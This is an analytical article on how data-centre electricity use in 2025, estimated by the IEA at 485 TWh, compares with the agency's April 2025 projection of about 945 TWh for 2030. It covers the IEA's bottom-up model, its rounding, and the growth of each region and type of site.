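# How data-centre electricity use in 2025 compared with the IEA's projections

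## The two IEA reports and what they claim

Data centres are buildings that house computers for storing and processing data. Most of the computing needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models takes place in them. Nobody meters their worldwide electricity use, so the totals that governments, grid operators and journalists quote are estimates. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 32 member countries, is one of the main sources of these estimates. It collects energy data and advises governments.

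The IEA's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) projected how much electricity the world's data centres would use by 2030. A year later, its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) updated the projection and added an estimate for 2025. For both reports, Laura Cozzi was the director, Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh were the lead authors, and Davide D'Ambrosio and Vincent Jacamon worked on data-centre demand. The same team therefore made both the projection and the 2025 estimate that readers can check it against. The estimate comes from a model that starts from server shipments. The IEA published the estimate before the largest technology companies had reported their electricity use for 2025.

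### What a data centre contains

Servers, the computers that do the processing, use most of the electricity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report, puts their average share at around 60% in modern data centres, with storage systems at around 5% and networking equipment at up to 5%. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% at an efficient site run by a large technology company to over 30% at a less efficient site that a firm runs for itself. Every data centre also has lighting, office equipment, and rarely used batteries and backup generators for power cuts.

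A conventional server uses only ordinary processors (CPUs), while an accelerated server also has specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips run many calculations in parallel and perform most of the computation for training and running AI models. The IEA calls a site with large numbers of accelerated servers an AI-focused data centre; in 2025 it used the term "AI-optimised". The category refers to a kind of building, so its electricity use includes cooling and is not the same as AI's total electricity use.

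The IEA also sorts data centres by who runs them. Hyperscale data centres are the giant sites of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which are known as hyperscalers. Colocation data centres rent out space or computing to customers. Enterprise data centres belong to businesses and institutions that run them for their own use, and are typically smaller and less efficient. The IEA estimates that in 2025 hyperscale sites used 200 TWh, colocation sites 170 TWh and enterprise sites 115 TWh.

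### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, a unit of power that describes how much electricity equipment can draw at one moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, a unit of energy that describes how much electricity equipment used over a period, usually a year. For example, a 2-kilowatt electric heater has a power of 2 kilowatts however long it runs, and it uses 2 kilowatt-hours of energy every hour. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. That is about 59 kilowatt-hours for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, enough to run the heater for about 30 hours.

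The capacity factor links capacity in gigawatts to electricity use in terawatt-hours. It is actual use as a share of what the installed equipment would use at full power all year. Equipment drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh. The IEA gives the installed capacity of the world's data centres in 2025 as 114 GW, including cooling and power supply, which would use about 1,000 TWh at full power all year. The estimated actual use of 485 TWh is a little under half of that, and the IEA reports a capacity factor of 48%.

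Installed IT capacity is a narrower measure, the total rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment in place, which the IEA puts at 82 GW for 2025. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that computing equipment used all the electricity. On the IEA's figures, computing equipment used 352 TWh of data centres' 485 TWh in 2025, a PUE of 1.38. For every kilowatt-hour it used, another 0.38 kWh went to cooling, power supply and lighting.

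News reports nearly always give the size of planned data centres in gigawatts, and the figure is often the most power a site could draw once it is full. Converting these figures into terawatt-hours requires assumptions about how much equipment the owner will install, when, and how hard it will run.

### The headline claims

The table sets out the central claims of the two reports.

| | IEA, April 2025 | IEA, April 2026 |
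|---|---|---|
| Base year and its total | 2024: about 415 TWh | 2025: 485 TWh |
| Total in 2030 | about 945 TWh | 950 TWh in the text, 945 TWh in the annex |
| Growth of AI-focused data centres to 2030 | more than fourfold | about threefold |
| Share of world electricity in the base year | about 1.5% | 1.5% to 1.7% |
| Share of world electricity in 2030 | just under 3% | about 3% |

The two reports' projections look different mostly because they use different base years. In 2025 the IEA projected that total use would "more than double" by 2030 and that use by AI-optimised sites would more than quadruple. In 2026 it projected that total use would roughly double and that use by AI-focused sites would triple. These later multiples start from 2025, after a year of growth. The IEA estimates that use by AI-focused sites grew by 50% in that year. A 50% rise followed by a tripling gives a factor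 of 4.5, which is consistent with the earlier projection.

The 2026 report also gave the first growth figures for 2025. The IEA's April 2026 press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, reported that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, while the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%.

### A conditional projection

Both 2030 totals come from the IEA's Base Case, its central projection of how much electricity data centres would use if AI adoption, investment and the supply of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment develop roughly as the agency expects. If one of those conditions fails, the total will be different even if the model is sound. The projection's main input is the IT industry's near-term projections of server shipments.

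For that reason the IEA publishes three alternatives alongside it:

- **Lift-Off Case:** AI adoption is stronger, and the bottlenecks in chips, equipment and grid connections ease over time.
- **High Efficiency Case:** demand for AI and other digital services is the same as in the Base Case, but better software, hardware and buildings meet it with less electricity.
- **Headwinds Case:** adoption is slower, companies struggle to earn money from AI, and local constraints delay construction.

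The IEA gave two reasons for working with cases. The first is "substantial uncertainty both about data centre consumption today and in the future". The second is that a data centre can be running within two to three years, while power plants and transmission lines take longer to plan and build, so their planners have to commit money before they know which case will occur.

The data-centre projections are also used in the long-term scenarios of the *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's flagship annual study. Its Stated Policies Scenario reflects policies that governments have adopted or announced, and covers the whole energy system rather than a single sector as the Base Case does.

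The Base Case of April 2025 starts from 2024, so 2025 is the first of the six yearly steps to 2030 and the first that can be checked. The IEA says growth in 2025 was "in line with IEA projections". Its figures for both years are modelled estimates, including the 415 TWh for 2024, and a change to either would change the growth rate.

### One result in several roundings

The growth in 2025 appears in different forms, sometimes within the same document, and a reader could mistake them for different findings. The annex of the 2026 report gives the most exact figures for electricity use, 416 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. The increase is 69 TWh, or 16.6%, which rounds to the 17% in the executive summary and press release. (Starting from the more familiar 415 TWh gives 16.9%, which also rounds to 17%.) In the first chapter, the IEA describes the same numbers more loosely, as growth of "more than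 15%", an addition of "around 70" TWh, and a total of "almost 500 TWh". "Almost 20%" would be an even coarser rounding of the same increase.

The 20% figure in that chapter refers only to four hyperscalers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), whose combined electricity use grew by that much in 2024, to 110 TWh.

The IEA also gives different figures for data centres' share of world electricity use in 2025. The share is "slightly more than 1.5%" in one chapter, 1.5% in another and around 1.7% in a third. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh. Dividing 485 TWh by that gives 1.7%, so the highest of the three figures is the most accurate.

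The 2026 report also projects more than 1,000 TWh of electricity generation for data centres in 2030. This does not conflict with a consumption total of about 945 TWh, because generation, as the IEA defines it, also includes the electricity that power plants use themselves and the electricity lost in the grid on the way to the customer.

### Why 945 became 950

The projected 2030 total seems to have risen by 5 TWh between the two reports, and at least one reader, a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, took the rise as real. In *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post on the 2026 report, the reviewer wrote that the IEA had raised the figure "marginally to 950 TWh", and took this as a sign that the demand behind the AI boom remained strong.

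The annex of the 2026 report does not support this, because it gives the Base Case total for 2030 as 945 TWh, the same as in the previous year's report. The entries for the three types of data centre (378, 355 and 213 TWh) add up to 946, which is consistent with 945 after rounding but not with 950. The IEA wrote "around 950 TWh" in the body of the report, but the executive summary omits "around" and puts 950 in the same sentence as an unrounded 485, which makes the 950 look more exact than it is.

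The regional figures support the same reading. In 2025 the IEA projected that data-centre electricity use would grow by around 240 TWh in the United States, 175 TWh in China and more than 45 TWh in Europe between 2024 and 2030. The 2026 annex implies increases of 243, 175 and 46 TWh.

The IEA probably did not reprint an old table and update only the text, since the annex has a new 2035 figure for the Lift-Off Case. The agency also seems to round 945 to 950 routinely. On a topic page of its website, it describes data-centre demand as "more than doubling to around 950" TWh by 2030. That phrase fits only growth from 2024, the base year of the first report, because 950 TWh is just short of double 485 TWh. On the same page, the IEA describes this demand as slightly more than the entire electricity consumption of Japan, a comparison it had earlier made for 945 TWh.

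The 2026 report exists in at least two versions, which leaves a small doubt about the document itself. The annex figures above are from a copy in the files of Québec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie. The PDF of *Key Questions on Energy and AI* on the IEA's server lists one more contributor. The Québec copy also has an inconsistency that a correction might remove, because the lowest value for 2035 in its annex is well above the low end of the range in its text. That inconsistency concerns the alternative cases and a later year, so it gives no particular reason to distrust the Base Case total for 2030. Even if 950 TWh is a true revision, it differs by only half a percent from 945 TWh, the figure to compare 2025 against.

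## How the IEA calculates data-centre electricity use

The 2025 total of 485 TWh comes from a model that the IEA describes in Annex A of its 2026 report. The model is "bottom-up", meaning that it adds up the electricity use of individual pieces of equipment rather than starting from electricity bills or meter readings. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the approach over two decades. They use it for US data centres, and the IEA applies it worldwide.

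The IEA begins with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, works out how many are in use, and multiplies that number by their average power. It then adds the power used by storage and network equipment, and scales up the result to include cooling and other overheads.

### Counting the servers in use

The IEA takes its central input, annual server shipments, from the International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. It compares IDC's figures with data from two other research firms, Omdia and SemiAnalysis, and from the Borderstep Institute in Germany.

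Owners keep servers for several years, so the stock in use in 2025 consists of that year's shipments and most of the shipments from the previous four or five years. If one million servers ship each year, a five-year lifetime gives a stock of five million, while a four-year lifetime gives four million, which would use a fifth less electricity. The IEA took its lifetimes from *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the Berkeley model at the time. In that version, the average lifetime of a server was 4.4 years until 2019 and rose to 5.7 years by 2023. In 2025 the IEA expected the world's stock of servers to grow by more than 60% by 2030, and attributed about a third of the increase to longer lifetimes.

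Shipment figures are themselves estimates, particularly for AI chips. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) updated the Berkeley model in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, two months after the IEA's report. They explain that market researchers estimate revenue from chip sales, then convert it into units using average prices and a likely mix of products. Chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use are especially hard to count, because the companies rarely disclose how many they install.

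The figures can therefore change a lot from one release to the next. Smith and colleagues found that recent forecasts of AI-chip shipments in 2030 were as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, even though revenue forecasts had risen. The market had moved towards fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Later releases also reported lower GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024, so new data can change estimates for past years as well as forecasts.

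### The power of one server

A server's rated power is the most it could draw according to its manufacturer, and it varies with the chips inside. In its 2025 report, the IEA put the rated power of a server with two accelerator chips at less than 2 kilowatts, while a server with eight can exceed 10 kilowatts. Servers may not reach their rated power in operation, so the IEA uses a separate figure for the maximum they actually draw.

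The average also depends on idle power and utilisation. Idle power is what a server draws when it is switched on but has no useful work to do. The IEA puts it at around 35% of rated power in modern servers, down from around 60% in 2010. Utilisation is the share of available computing resources in use over a period. The IEA's figures for average utilisation range from below 20% at small, inefficient enterprise sites to as much as 50% at hyperscale sites.

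The formula for a server's average power is:

server power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

A hypothetical server has a maximum power of 1,000 watts, an idle power of 350 watts and a utilisation of 30%. The gap between maximum and idle power is 650 watts, and 30% of that is 195 watts. Adding the idle power gives an average of 545 watts, so the server uses about 4,770 kilowatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year.

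Almost two-thirds of this is idle power, which the server would draw even if nobody used it. Doubling its utilisation to 60% would therefore raise its average power by only 36%, to 740 watts. Idle power also explains how data centres can have a capacity factor of about one half even though their servers do useful work much less than half the time. At 20% utilisation, the hypothetical server would draw 480 watts, or 48% of its maximum.

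### Storage, networks and buildings

The IEA uses simpler methods for storage and network equipment than for servers. It estimates the stock of storage drives from hard-disk shipments and a US estimate of the split between hard disks and solid-state drives, and it keeps their utilisation constant. It estimates network equipment from the number of network ports per server and assumes 100% utilisation. The model includes switches and similar devices inside data centres, but not the mobile masts and other networks that connect data centres to their users. Storage and networking together use only about a tenth of data centres' electricity, so errors in these estimates have less effect than errors in the server estimates.

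Finally, the IEA accounts for cooling and the building's other electricity use by multiplying the computing equipment's use by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) value for each region and type of site. PUE differs between regions because hot places need more cooling. In 2025, the average was 1.30 in the United States and 1.88 in the Middle East. The IEA's values draw on a 2022 study by Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet, who modelled data centres in different US climates.

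The formula for a region's total is:

total electricity use = sum over the three types of site of (servers + storage + network equipment) × PUE

The IEA also estimates where the equipment is. It relies mainly on IDC's regional breakdown, which it refines with a World Bank index of digital adoption, revenue data for local data-centre markets, and databases of data-centre projects.

### Rebuilding the 2025 total

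The annex of the 2026 report contains enough detail to repeat the last step of the calculation for 2025. The table gives the IEA's figures.

| Type of site | Installed IT capacity (GW) | IT electricity use (TWh) | PUE | Total electricity use (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 39 | 177 | 1.13 | 200 |
| Colocation | 28 | 114 | 1.49 | 170 |
| Enterprise | 16 | 61 | 1.89 | 115 |
| All | 82 | 352 | 1.38 | 485 |

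(The capacities of the three types add up to 83 GW because of rounding.)

If all 82 GW of computing equipment had run at full power all year, it would have used 718 TWh. The IEA's estimate of 352 TWh is 49% of that. Multiplying 352 TWh by the average PUE of 1.38 gives 486 TWh, and multiplying separately for each type of site gives 485 TWh.

Enterprise data centres, the least efficient type, account for 17% of the electricity that computing equipment uses but about 40% of the overhead. The average PUE can therefore fall because a larger share of servers is in hyperscale buildings, even if no building becomes more efficient.

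The IEA also assumes that each type of site became more efficient in 2025. For example, the PUE of colocation sites falls from 1.53 to 1.49. To estimate these changes, the IEA draws on improvements Google has reported at its own data centres. Those improvements may be a poor guide to a bank's server room or a small colocation site. If each type had kept its 2024 PUE, the total for 2025 would have been about 493 TWh instead of 485 TWh.

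The IEA's total of 485 TWh can also be checked using the capacity of whole data centres. A capacity of 114 GW at a capacity factor of 48% gives 479 TWh, which is 6 TWh lower. Rounding explains the difference, since 114.4 GW and 48.4% would round to the published figures and give 485 TWh.

This check confirms only that the annex is internally consistent. The 114 GW is close to 82 GW multiplied by 1.38, and roughly the same ratio holds for each type of site, so the IEA seems to derive the 114 GW from the 82 GW. If the 82 GW were wrong, the 114 GW would be wrong too, and the two calculations would still agree.

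### US estimates applied to the world

Several of the model's inputs describe servers in the United States. The IEA takes the lifetime, power, idle power and utilisation of servers from Shehabi and colleagues, with some additional evidence on idle power from a database of server tests. The types of storage drive and their utilisation are also US estimates. (According to the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), a set of slides from February of that year, the agency relied on IDC for operating data as well as for the stock of equipment. The annexes of both reports credit the operating data mainly to the Berkeley researchers.)

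Computing equipment in the United States used 173 of the 352 TWh that such equipment used worldwide in 2025, or about half. For the other half, the IEA in effect assumes that a server behaves like a US server in the same type of data centre. The regional capacity factors are consistent with this assumption. They range only from 45% in Africa and the Middle East to 50% in the United States, and differences in the mix of sites could explain that range. The IEA's worldwide figure for enterprise sites is also 45%.

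The assumption is understandable, since comparable data from elsewhere are scarce. In 2025 the IEA noted "substantial data gaps" for China, the second-largest market. But the assumption means the estimate for China contains little direct information about how heavily Chinese operators use their servers.

### How small errors move the total

The table gives rough calculations, based on the figures above, of how the 2025 total would change if one assumption were slightly different. The first two calculations assume that every server in the world is like the invented one and that servers use around 60% of data-centre electricity, as the IEA estimates.

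| Change in one assumption | Change in the 2025 total |
|---|---|
| Utilisation is 35% instead of 30% | +24 TWh |
| Idle power is 40% of maximum power instead of 35% | +26 TWh |
| Average PUE is 1.43 instead of 1.38 | +18 TWh |
| Computing equipment outside the United States uses 10% more electricity | +26 TWh |

Each change is 4% to 5% of the total, which is small for an estimate of this kind. But each is at least a quarter of the IEA's estimated growth in electricity use in 2025 (69 TWh).

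Such an error distorts the growth figure mainly when it affects only one year. If utilisation were five percentage points too low in both 2024 and 2025, both totals would be about 5% too low and the growth rate would hardly change. If operators ran their servers harder in 2025 than in 2024 and the model did not reflect it, only the 2025 total would be too low. An extra five percentage points of utilisation in that year alone would raise growth from 17% to about 22%.

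Utilisation is also one of the least certain inputs. The 2024 version of the Berkeley model assumed an average utilisation of 40% for AI servers that answer users' requests. Industry experts later told Smith and colleagues that this was probably much too high, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and many are underused the rest of the time. In the updated model, utilisation of these servers reaches only 20% in 2030. For a server whose idle power is 20% of its maximum, reducing utilisation from 40% to 20% cuts average power by almost a third.

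The power AI servers use when idle is also uncertain. Smith and colleagues assume that they idle at 20% of their rated power, in line with laboratory measurements. Some industry experts suggested the figure could be as high as 50% in commercial data centres, where operators keep servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly. A hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure, but could not confirm that it holds once customers install and configure the equipment.

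The researchers tested several such assumptions in their projection for the United States in 2030, which is 649 TWh in their central case:

- Raising both the idle power of AI servers and the utilisation of those that answer requests from 20% to 30% increases the total by 21%.
- Reducing shipments of AI chips by 15% lowers it by 11%.
- Shortening the lifetime of AI servers from five years to four lowers it by 9%.

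The same changes would have a smaller effect on a world total for 2025, because AI servers make up a much smaller share of electricity use in 2025 than in the 2030 projection.

Revisions to shipment figures can have a larger effect than any of these. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, but their projection for the United States in 2030 is about 50% higher than the IEA's 426 TWh. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. Their data include information up to November 2025.

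The gap does not show that the IEA's estimate for 2025 is too low. It concerns a year for which nearly all the relevant shipment figures are still forecasts. The revisions to the Berkeley model also have opposing effects, since lower utilisation reduces the estimate for a given number of servers and more powerful chips increase it.

### What the estimate shares with the projection

Annex A of the IEA's 2025 report describes the same model with the same formulas and nearly the same wording. The 2026 version adds newer data from Omdia and uses project databases to help divide capacity among regions. It also renames the "load factor" the "capacity factor".

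Both annexes cite the same central input, a 2024 IDC dataset with shipment projections for 2019 to 2028. Because the dataset dates from 2024, its figures for 2025 are forecasts. Unless the IEA replaced them, its estimate of actual electricity use in 2025 starts from the same shipment forecast as its earlier projection.

The published results suggest that it did not replace them, at least for earlier years. Between the two annexes, the 2024 figures stayed at 416 TWh for total electricity use and 68 GW for installed IT capacity, while the 2023 total changed from 361 to 360 TWh. Central and South America had one of the larger relative changes, from 1.7 to 1.4 TWh in 2024, which could be a result of the new method for dividing capacity among regions. By contrast, when Smith and colleagues put newer shipment data into the Berkeley model and revised their assumptions, their estimates for past years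 fell slightly.

The IEA may have used a more recent IDC dataset for 2025 without updating the reference. An oversight seems less likely because the agency did update its Omdia reference, but the annex does not rule it out.

The shared data affect the growth figure more than the total. Installed IT capacity rose from 68 GW in 2024 to 82 GW in 2025, and most of the equipment in use in 2025 was already there in 2024. A wrong forecast of 2025 shipments would therefore change only a modest part of the total. But those shipments account for the growth between the two years, and the IEA compared that growth with its projection when it described 2025 as "in line" with expectations.

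The agreement is still somewhat informative. The IEA compared the IDC figures with Omdia data from 2026, and says it supplements shipment data by tracking data-centre projects in detail. If deliveries or construction in 2025 had fallen far short of the forecast, these sources would probably have shown it. The annex does not explain how the IEA chooses between conflicting sources, so it is unclear how large a discrepancy would have led the IEA to change its estimate.

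Comparing the IEA's shipment figures with other shipment data cannot reveal errors in the model's other inputs, such as its assumptions about idle power and utilisation. If servers used 10% more electricity than those assumptions imply, the estimate for 2025 and the projection for 2030 would both be too low by a similar proportion, and 2025 would still appear to be on the projected path. Detecting the error would require evidence from outside the model, such as metered electricity use.

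Smith and colleagues state more explicitly that their 2025 results include some projections. They treat 2024 as the last historical year in their analysis because their main shipment data cover only the first three quarters of 2025. The IEA labels its 2025 total as an estimate ("2025e") in the opening chart of its report, but the executive summary gives the 17% growth without that qualification.

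## Total electricity use in 2025 against the projected path

The IEA says that data centres' electricity use grew in 2025 "in line with IEA projections". That is a fair description of the world total, although a wide range of other results would have fitted it too. The description fits the regions poorly, because the IEA itself estimates that growth was faster in the United States, and slower in China and Europe, than the average pace the April 2025 report implied.

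### A projection without a figure for 2025

The annex of the IEA's April 2025 report gives no projected total for 2025 to compare with the estimate of 485 TWh. It gives totals only for 2020, 2023, 2024, 2030 and 2035. The IEA's model probably produced a value for 2025, because a chart in the same report shows the Base Case as a line from 2020 to 2035. But the chart's vertical axis is marked only every 500 TWh, so the value can't be read precisely. A note on the online version, the IEA's *Global data centre electricity consumption by sensitivity case, 2020-2035* (2025), says the data are not available for download. The 2026 report does not give the value either, so the words "in line" can't be checked against a published number.

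The IEA's April 2025 report projected that data-centre electricity use would grow by an average of around 15% a year, from 416 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. The estimated growth of 17% in 2025 is slightly above that average. But the average doesn't show how much growth the IEA expected in any single year, so readers have to estimate a 2025 figure from the 2024 and 2030 totals.

### Two ways to draw the path

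The simplest way to reconstruct the projected path is to assume that electricity use grows by the same percentage every year. To rise from 416 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, it would have to grow by 14.7% a year, which gives a total of 477 TWh for 2025.

On a straight-line path, data centres instead add the same number of terawatt-hours every year. A sixth of the total increase of 529 TWh is 88 TWh, which gives 504 TWh for 2025. Percentage growth is 21% in the first year and falls each year as the total gets larger.

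The table shows both paths in TWh. The last column starts from the 2025 estimate and reaches 945 TWh by constant growth from there.

| Year | Constant growth from 2024 | Straight line from 2024 | 2025 estimate, then constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 416 | 416 | 416 |
| 2025 | 477 | 504 | 485 |
| 2026 | 547 | 592 | 554 |
| 2027 | 627 | 681 | 633 |
| 2028 | 719 | 769 | 724 |
| 2029 | 824 | 857 | 827 |
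| 2030 | 945 | 945 | 945 |

The estimate of 485 TWh is 8 TWh above the constant-growth path and 19 TWh below the straight-line path. The difference is no more than 4%, whichever path is closer to the Base Case.

The sector's history supports assuming a constant percentage growth rate rather than a straight line. Data centres' electricity use has compounded at a rising rate, which the IEA estimates at 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 10% a year from 2015 to 2024. A straight line would require growth to jump to 21% in 2025 and then immediately slow.

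The later part of the Base Case suggests instead that the agency's unpublished value for 2025 could be higher than the 477 TWh on the constant-growth path. From 2030 to 2035 the total rises by only about 250 TWh, or 50 TWh a year, whereas constant growth would add 121 TWh in 2030 alone. Such a drop would be abrupt, so the agency's actual path may begin to flatten before 2030. It would then have to run above the constant-growth path in the earlier years, and its value for 2025 could even be higher than 485 TWh. This is weak evidence, since the agency calls its 2035 figures exploratory, but it is a reason not to conclude from the 8 TWh difference that 2025 exceeded the projection.

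### An easy test to pass

The two reconstructions of the projected path give totals of 477 and 504 TWh for 2025, which correspond to growth of 15% and 21%.

A forecast that simply repeated 2024's growth rate would also have been close. The April 2025 annex implies that electricity use grew by 15% in 2024, from 361 to 416 TWh. The same percentage growth in 2025 would have given 479 TWh, within 6 TWh of the later estimate.

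The 27 TWh gap between the two reconstructions is also about as large as the effect of a modest error in one of the model's assumptions, such as average utilisation or the power that servers draw when idle. The projection and the estimate probably share a forecast of server shipments, so some of their agreement may come from the shared data. Only evidence from outside the model can show whether 485 TWh is right.

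The table includes the IEA's alternative cases. It shows the same two reconstructions applied to the 2030 total that the agency published for each case in April 2025.

| Case | Total in 2030 (TWh) | 2025 with constant growth (TWh) | 2025 on a straight line (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 669 | 450 | 458 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 463 | 479 |
| Base | 945 | 477 | 504 |
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 501 | 557 |

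The estimate of 485 TWh falls inside the range for the Base Case and outside the ranges for the other three cases. It is furthest from the Headwinds Case, in which data centres would have added only about 34 to 42 TWh in 2025, compared with the estimated 69 TWh. It is much closer to the High Efficiency Case, falling 6 TWh outside that range.

This result supports the Base Case only if the cases had already diverged by 2025, and they may not have. Most of the servers running in 2025 were installed before the year began, and slower adoption or better software would take time to change total electricity use. The 2025 total could therefore have been much the same whether the world was heading for the Headwinds Case or the Base Case.

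### What remains to be added by 2030

Data-centre electricity use rose by 69 TWh in 2025, which is 13% of the increase projected between 2024 and 2030. Reaching the projected 945 TWh in 2030 would take another 460 TWh over five years, or growth of 14.3% a year. That is about two percentage points below the 2025 growth rate, so five more years at the 2025 rate would take electricity use above the projection.

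In terawatt-hours, though, growth has to speed up. The average increase from 2026 to 2030 would be 92 TWh a year, a third more than in 2025. At a constant growth rate of 14.3%, the yearly increase would rise from 69 TWh in 2026 to 118 TWh in 2030. Power plants and grids would therefore have to supply more electricity every year, even though growth slows in percentage terms.

Electricity use in 2025 does little to show whether data centres will reach 945 TWh in 2030. If the estimate for 2025 had been 460 TWh, a rise of less than 11%, use would have had to grow by 15.5% a year to reach that total. At 504 TWh, it would have had to grow by 13.4% a year. These rates differ by only about two percentage points, and both are close to the sector's growth in 2024 and 2025.

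### More computing, less overhead

The IEA estimates that computing equipment used 352 TWh in 2025, up 19% from 295 TWh in 2024. Cooling, power supply and lighting, which make up the rest of the total, used 133 TWh, up 10% from 121 TWh. This overhead therefore fell relative to the electricity used for computing.

Overhead grew more slowly because average PUE fell from 1.41 to 1.38, which saved about 11 TWh. At the 2024 PUE, 352 TWh of computing would have brought the total to about 496 TWh, an increase of 80 TWh instead of 69.

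About 3 TWh of that saving came from a shift in computing towards hyperscale and colocation sites, which have less overhead than enterprise sites. The other 8 TWh came from the efficiency gains that the agency assumes within each type of site. Without those gains, growth in 2025 would have been about 19% instead of 17%.

In its Base Case, the IEA projects that average PUE will fall to 1.29 by 2030, saving around 90 TWh a year by then. About a quarter of that fall took place in 2025, the first of the six years, which is faster than an even pace. If PUE had followed a straight line to 1.29, data centres would have used about 4 TWh more in 2025, too little to change the comparison with the projected path.

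The electricity use of computing equipment, which does not depend on PUE, is also consistent with the Base Case, in which it grows from 295 TWh in 2024 to 733 TWh in 2030. A constant growth rate would give 343 TWh for 2025 and a straight line would give 368 TWh. The estimate of 352 TWh falls between them, as the estimate for the total does.

Installed IT capacity also fell between the two projected paths. It rose from 68 to 82 GW in 2025, compared with 80 GW under constant growth and 86 GW on a straight line. Since the capacity factor hardly moved, nearly all of the extra electricity use in the model comes from the 14 GW of added equipment rather than from operators running their equipment harder. To reach the projected 174 GW in 2030, net additions would have to average 18 GW a year.

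### Hyperscale sites ahead, enterprise sites behind

Hyperscale sites account for about half of the increase in 2025, and colocation sites for more than a third. The table compares each type's increase with the one that the April 2025 projection implies for the first year. The lower end of each range assumes a constant percentage growth rate, and the upper end assumes the same increase every year.

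| Type of site | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Implied increase (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Growth needed per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 166 | 200 | 34 | 24 to 35 | 20% | 14% |
| Colocation | 144 | 170 | 26 | 23 to 35 | 18% | 16% |
| Enterprise | 106 | 115 | 9 | 13 to 18 | 8% | 13% |
| All | 416 | 485 | 69 | 61 to 88 | 17% | 14% |

Hyperscale sites were near the top of their range and colocation sites near the bottom of theirs, but computing equipment used about 21% more electricity in both. Colocation sites have a lower growth rate in the table only because the agency assumes their PUE improved more than that of hyperscale sites, which have little overhead left to cut.

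Electricity use grew faster at hyperscale sites than at colocation sites in 2025, reversing the order in 2024. The IEA estimates that use at hyperscale sites grew by 12% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, while use at colocation sites grew by 29% and then 18%.

Electricity use at enterprise sites was below the projected range in 2025. The shortfall was only 4 TWh, but it raises doubt about the projection for 2030. In the Base Case, these sites double their use from 106 TWh to 213 TWh by 2030. Their use grew by about 6% a year from 2020 to 2024 and by 8% in 2025, but it would now have to grow by about 13% a year to reach that level. If it continues to grow at the 2025 rate, it will reach about 173 TWh in 2030, which is 40 TWh less than projected.

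That would also be closer to the long-run trend. According to the IEA, enterprise sites' share of data-centre capacity fell from 85% in 2005 to 28% in 2024, as firms moved their computing to larger, more efficient buildings run by others. In the Base Case, this shift continues only slowly. If it goes faster, hyperscale and colocation sites will use some of the missing 40 TWh, but not all of it, because the same computing needs less cooling there.

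### The United States made up for China and Europe

The IEA projected increases by 2030 of around 240 TWh for the United States, 175 TWh for China and more than 45 TWh for Europe. The next table makes the same comparison for these regions, using the more exact figures in the annexes.

| Region | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Implied increase (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Growth needed per year to 2030 |
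|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 224 | 41 | 28 to 41 | 22% | 14% |
| China | 102 | 117 | 15 | 18 to 29 | 15% | 19% |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 4 | 6 to 8 | 6% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 63 | 72 | 9 | 8 to 11 | 14% | 12% |
| World | 416 | 485 | 69 | 61 to 88 | 17% | 14% |

Data centres in the United States used 41 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. This increase matches the straight-line path and is 13 TWh larger than it would be under constant percentage growth. The United States accounted for 59% of the world's increase in 2025, compared with 46% of the projected increase to 2030. China's share was 22%, compared with a projected 33%, and Europe's was 6%, compared with a projected 9%.

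Outside the United States, data centres' electricity use grew by 12%, from 233 to 261 TWh. Reaching the Base Case at a constant percentage rate would have required growth of 14%, to 266 TWh, and reaching it by equal annual increases would have required use of 281 TWh. The rest of the world as a whole was below the projected path by either calculation, and the world total was "in line" because the United States offset the shortfall.

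China has the widest gap between actual growth and the growth required to match the projection. Electricity use by its data centres grew by an estimated 21% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, and the IEA also puts average annual growth from 2015 to 2024 at 15%. Growth would have to rise to about 19% a year and stay there for use to reach the projected 277 TWh in 2030. In the Base Case, China's share of the world total also rises from about a quarter to 29%, but its actual share fell slightly in 2025.

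The IEA reports that China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs each in 2025 and upgraded the fibre-optic network for its "East Data, West Compute" programme. But it also reports that senior officials, including the president, warned against overinvestment and that developers cancelled many projects. The agency does not link any of this to its electricity estimate for the year.

In Europe, the entire 4 TWh increase came from computing equipment, which used 51 TWh in 2025, up from 47 TWh in 2024. Overhead stayed at 21 TWh because the assumed improvement in PUE offset the extra cooling. The European Union has lost market share over the past decade because its capacity grew more slowly than the world average. Its planned projects now total 2.3 times its installed capacity, enough to allow faster growth, but the IEA says the bloc will first have to overcome energy constraints.

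Electricity use in Asian and Pacific countries other than China rose from 48 to 56 TWh, accounting for most of the increase in the rest of the world. Africa, the Middle East and Central and South America together used less than 5 TWh in 2025, so even a doubling of their use would have added no more than about one percentage point to the world's growth rate.

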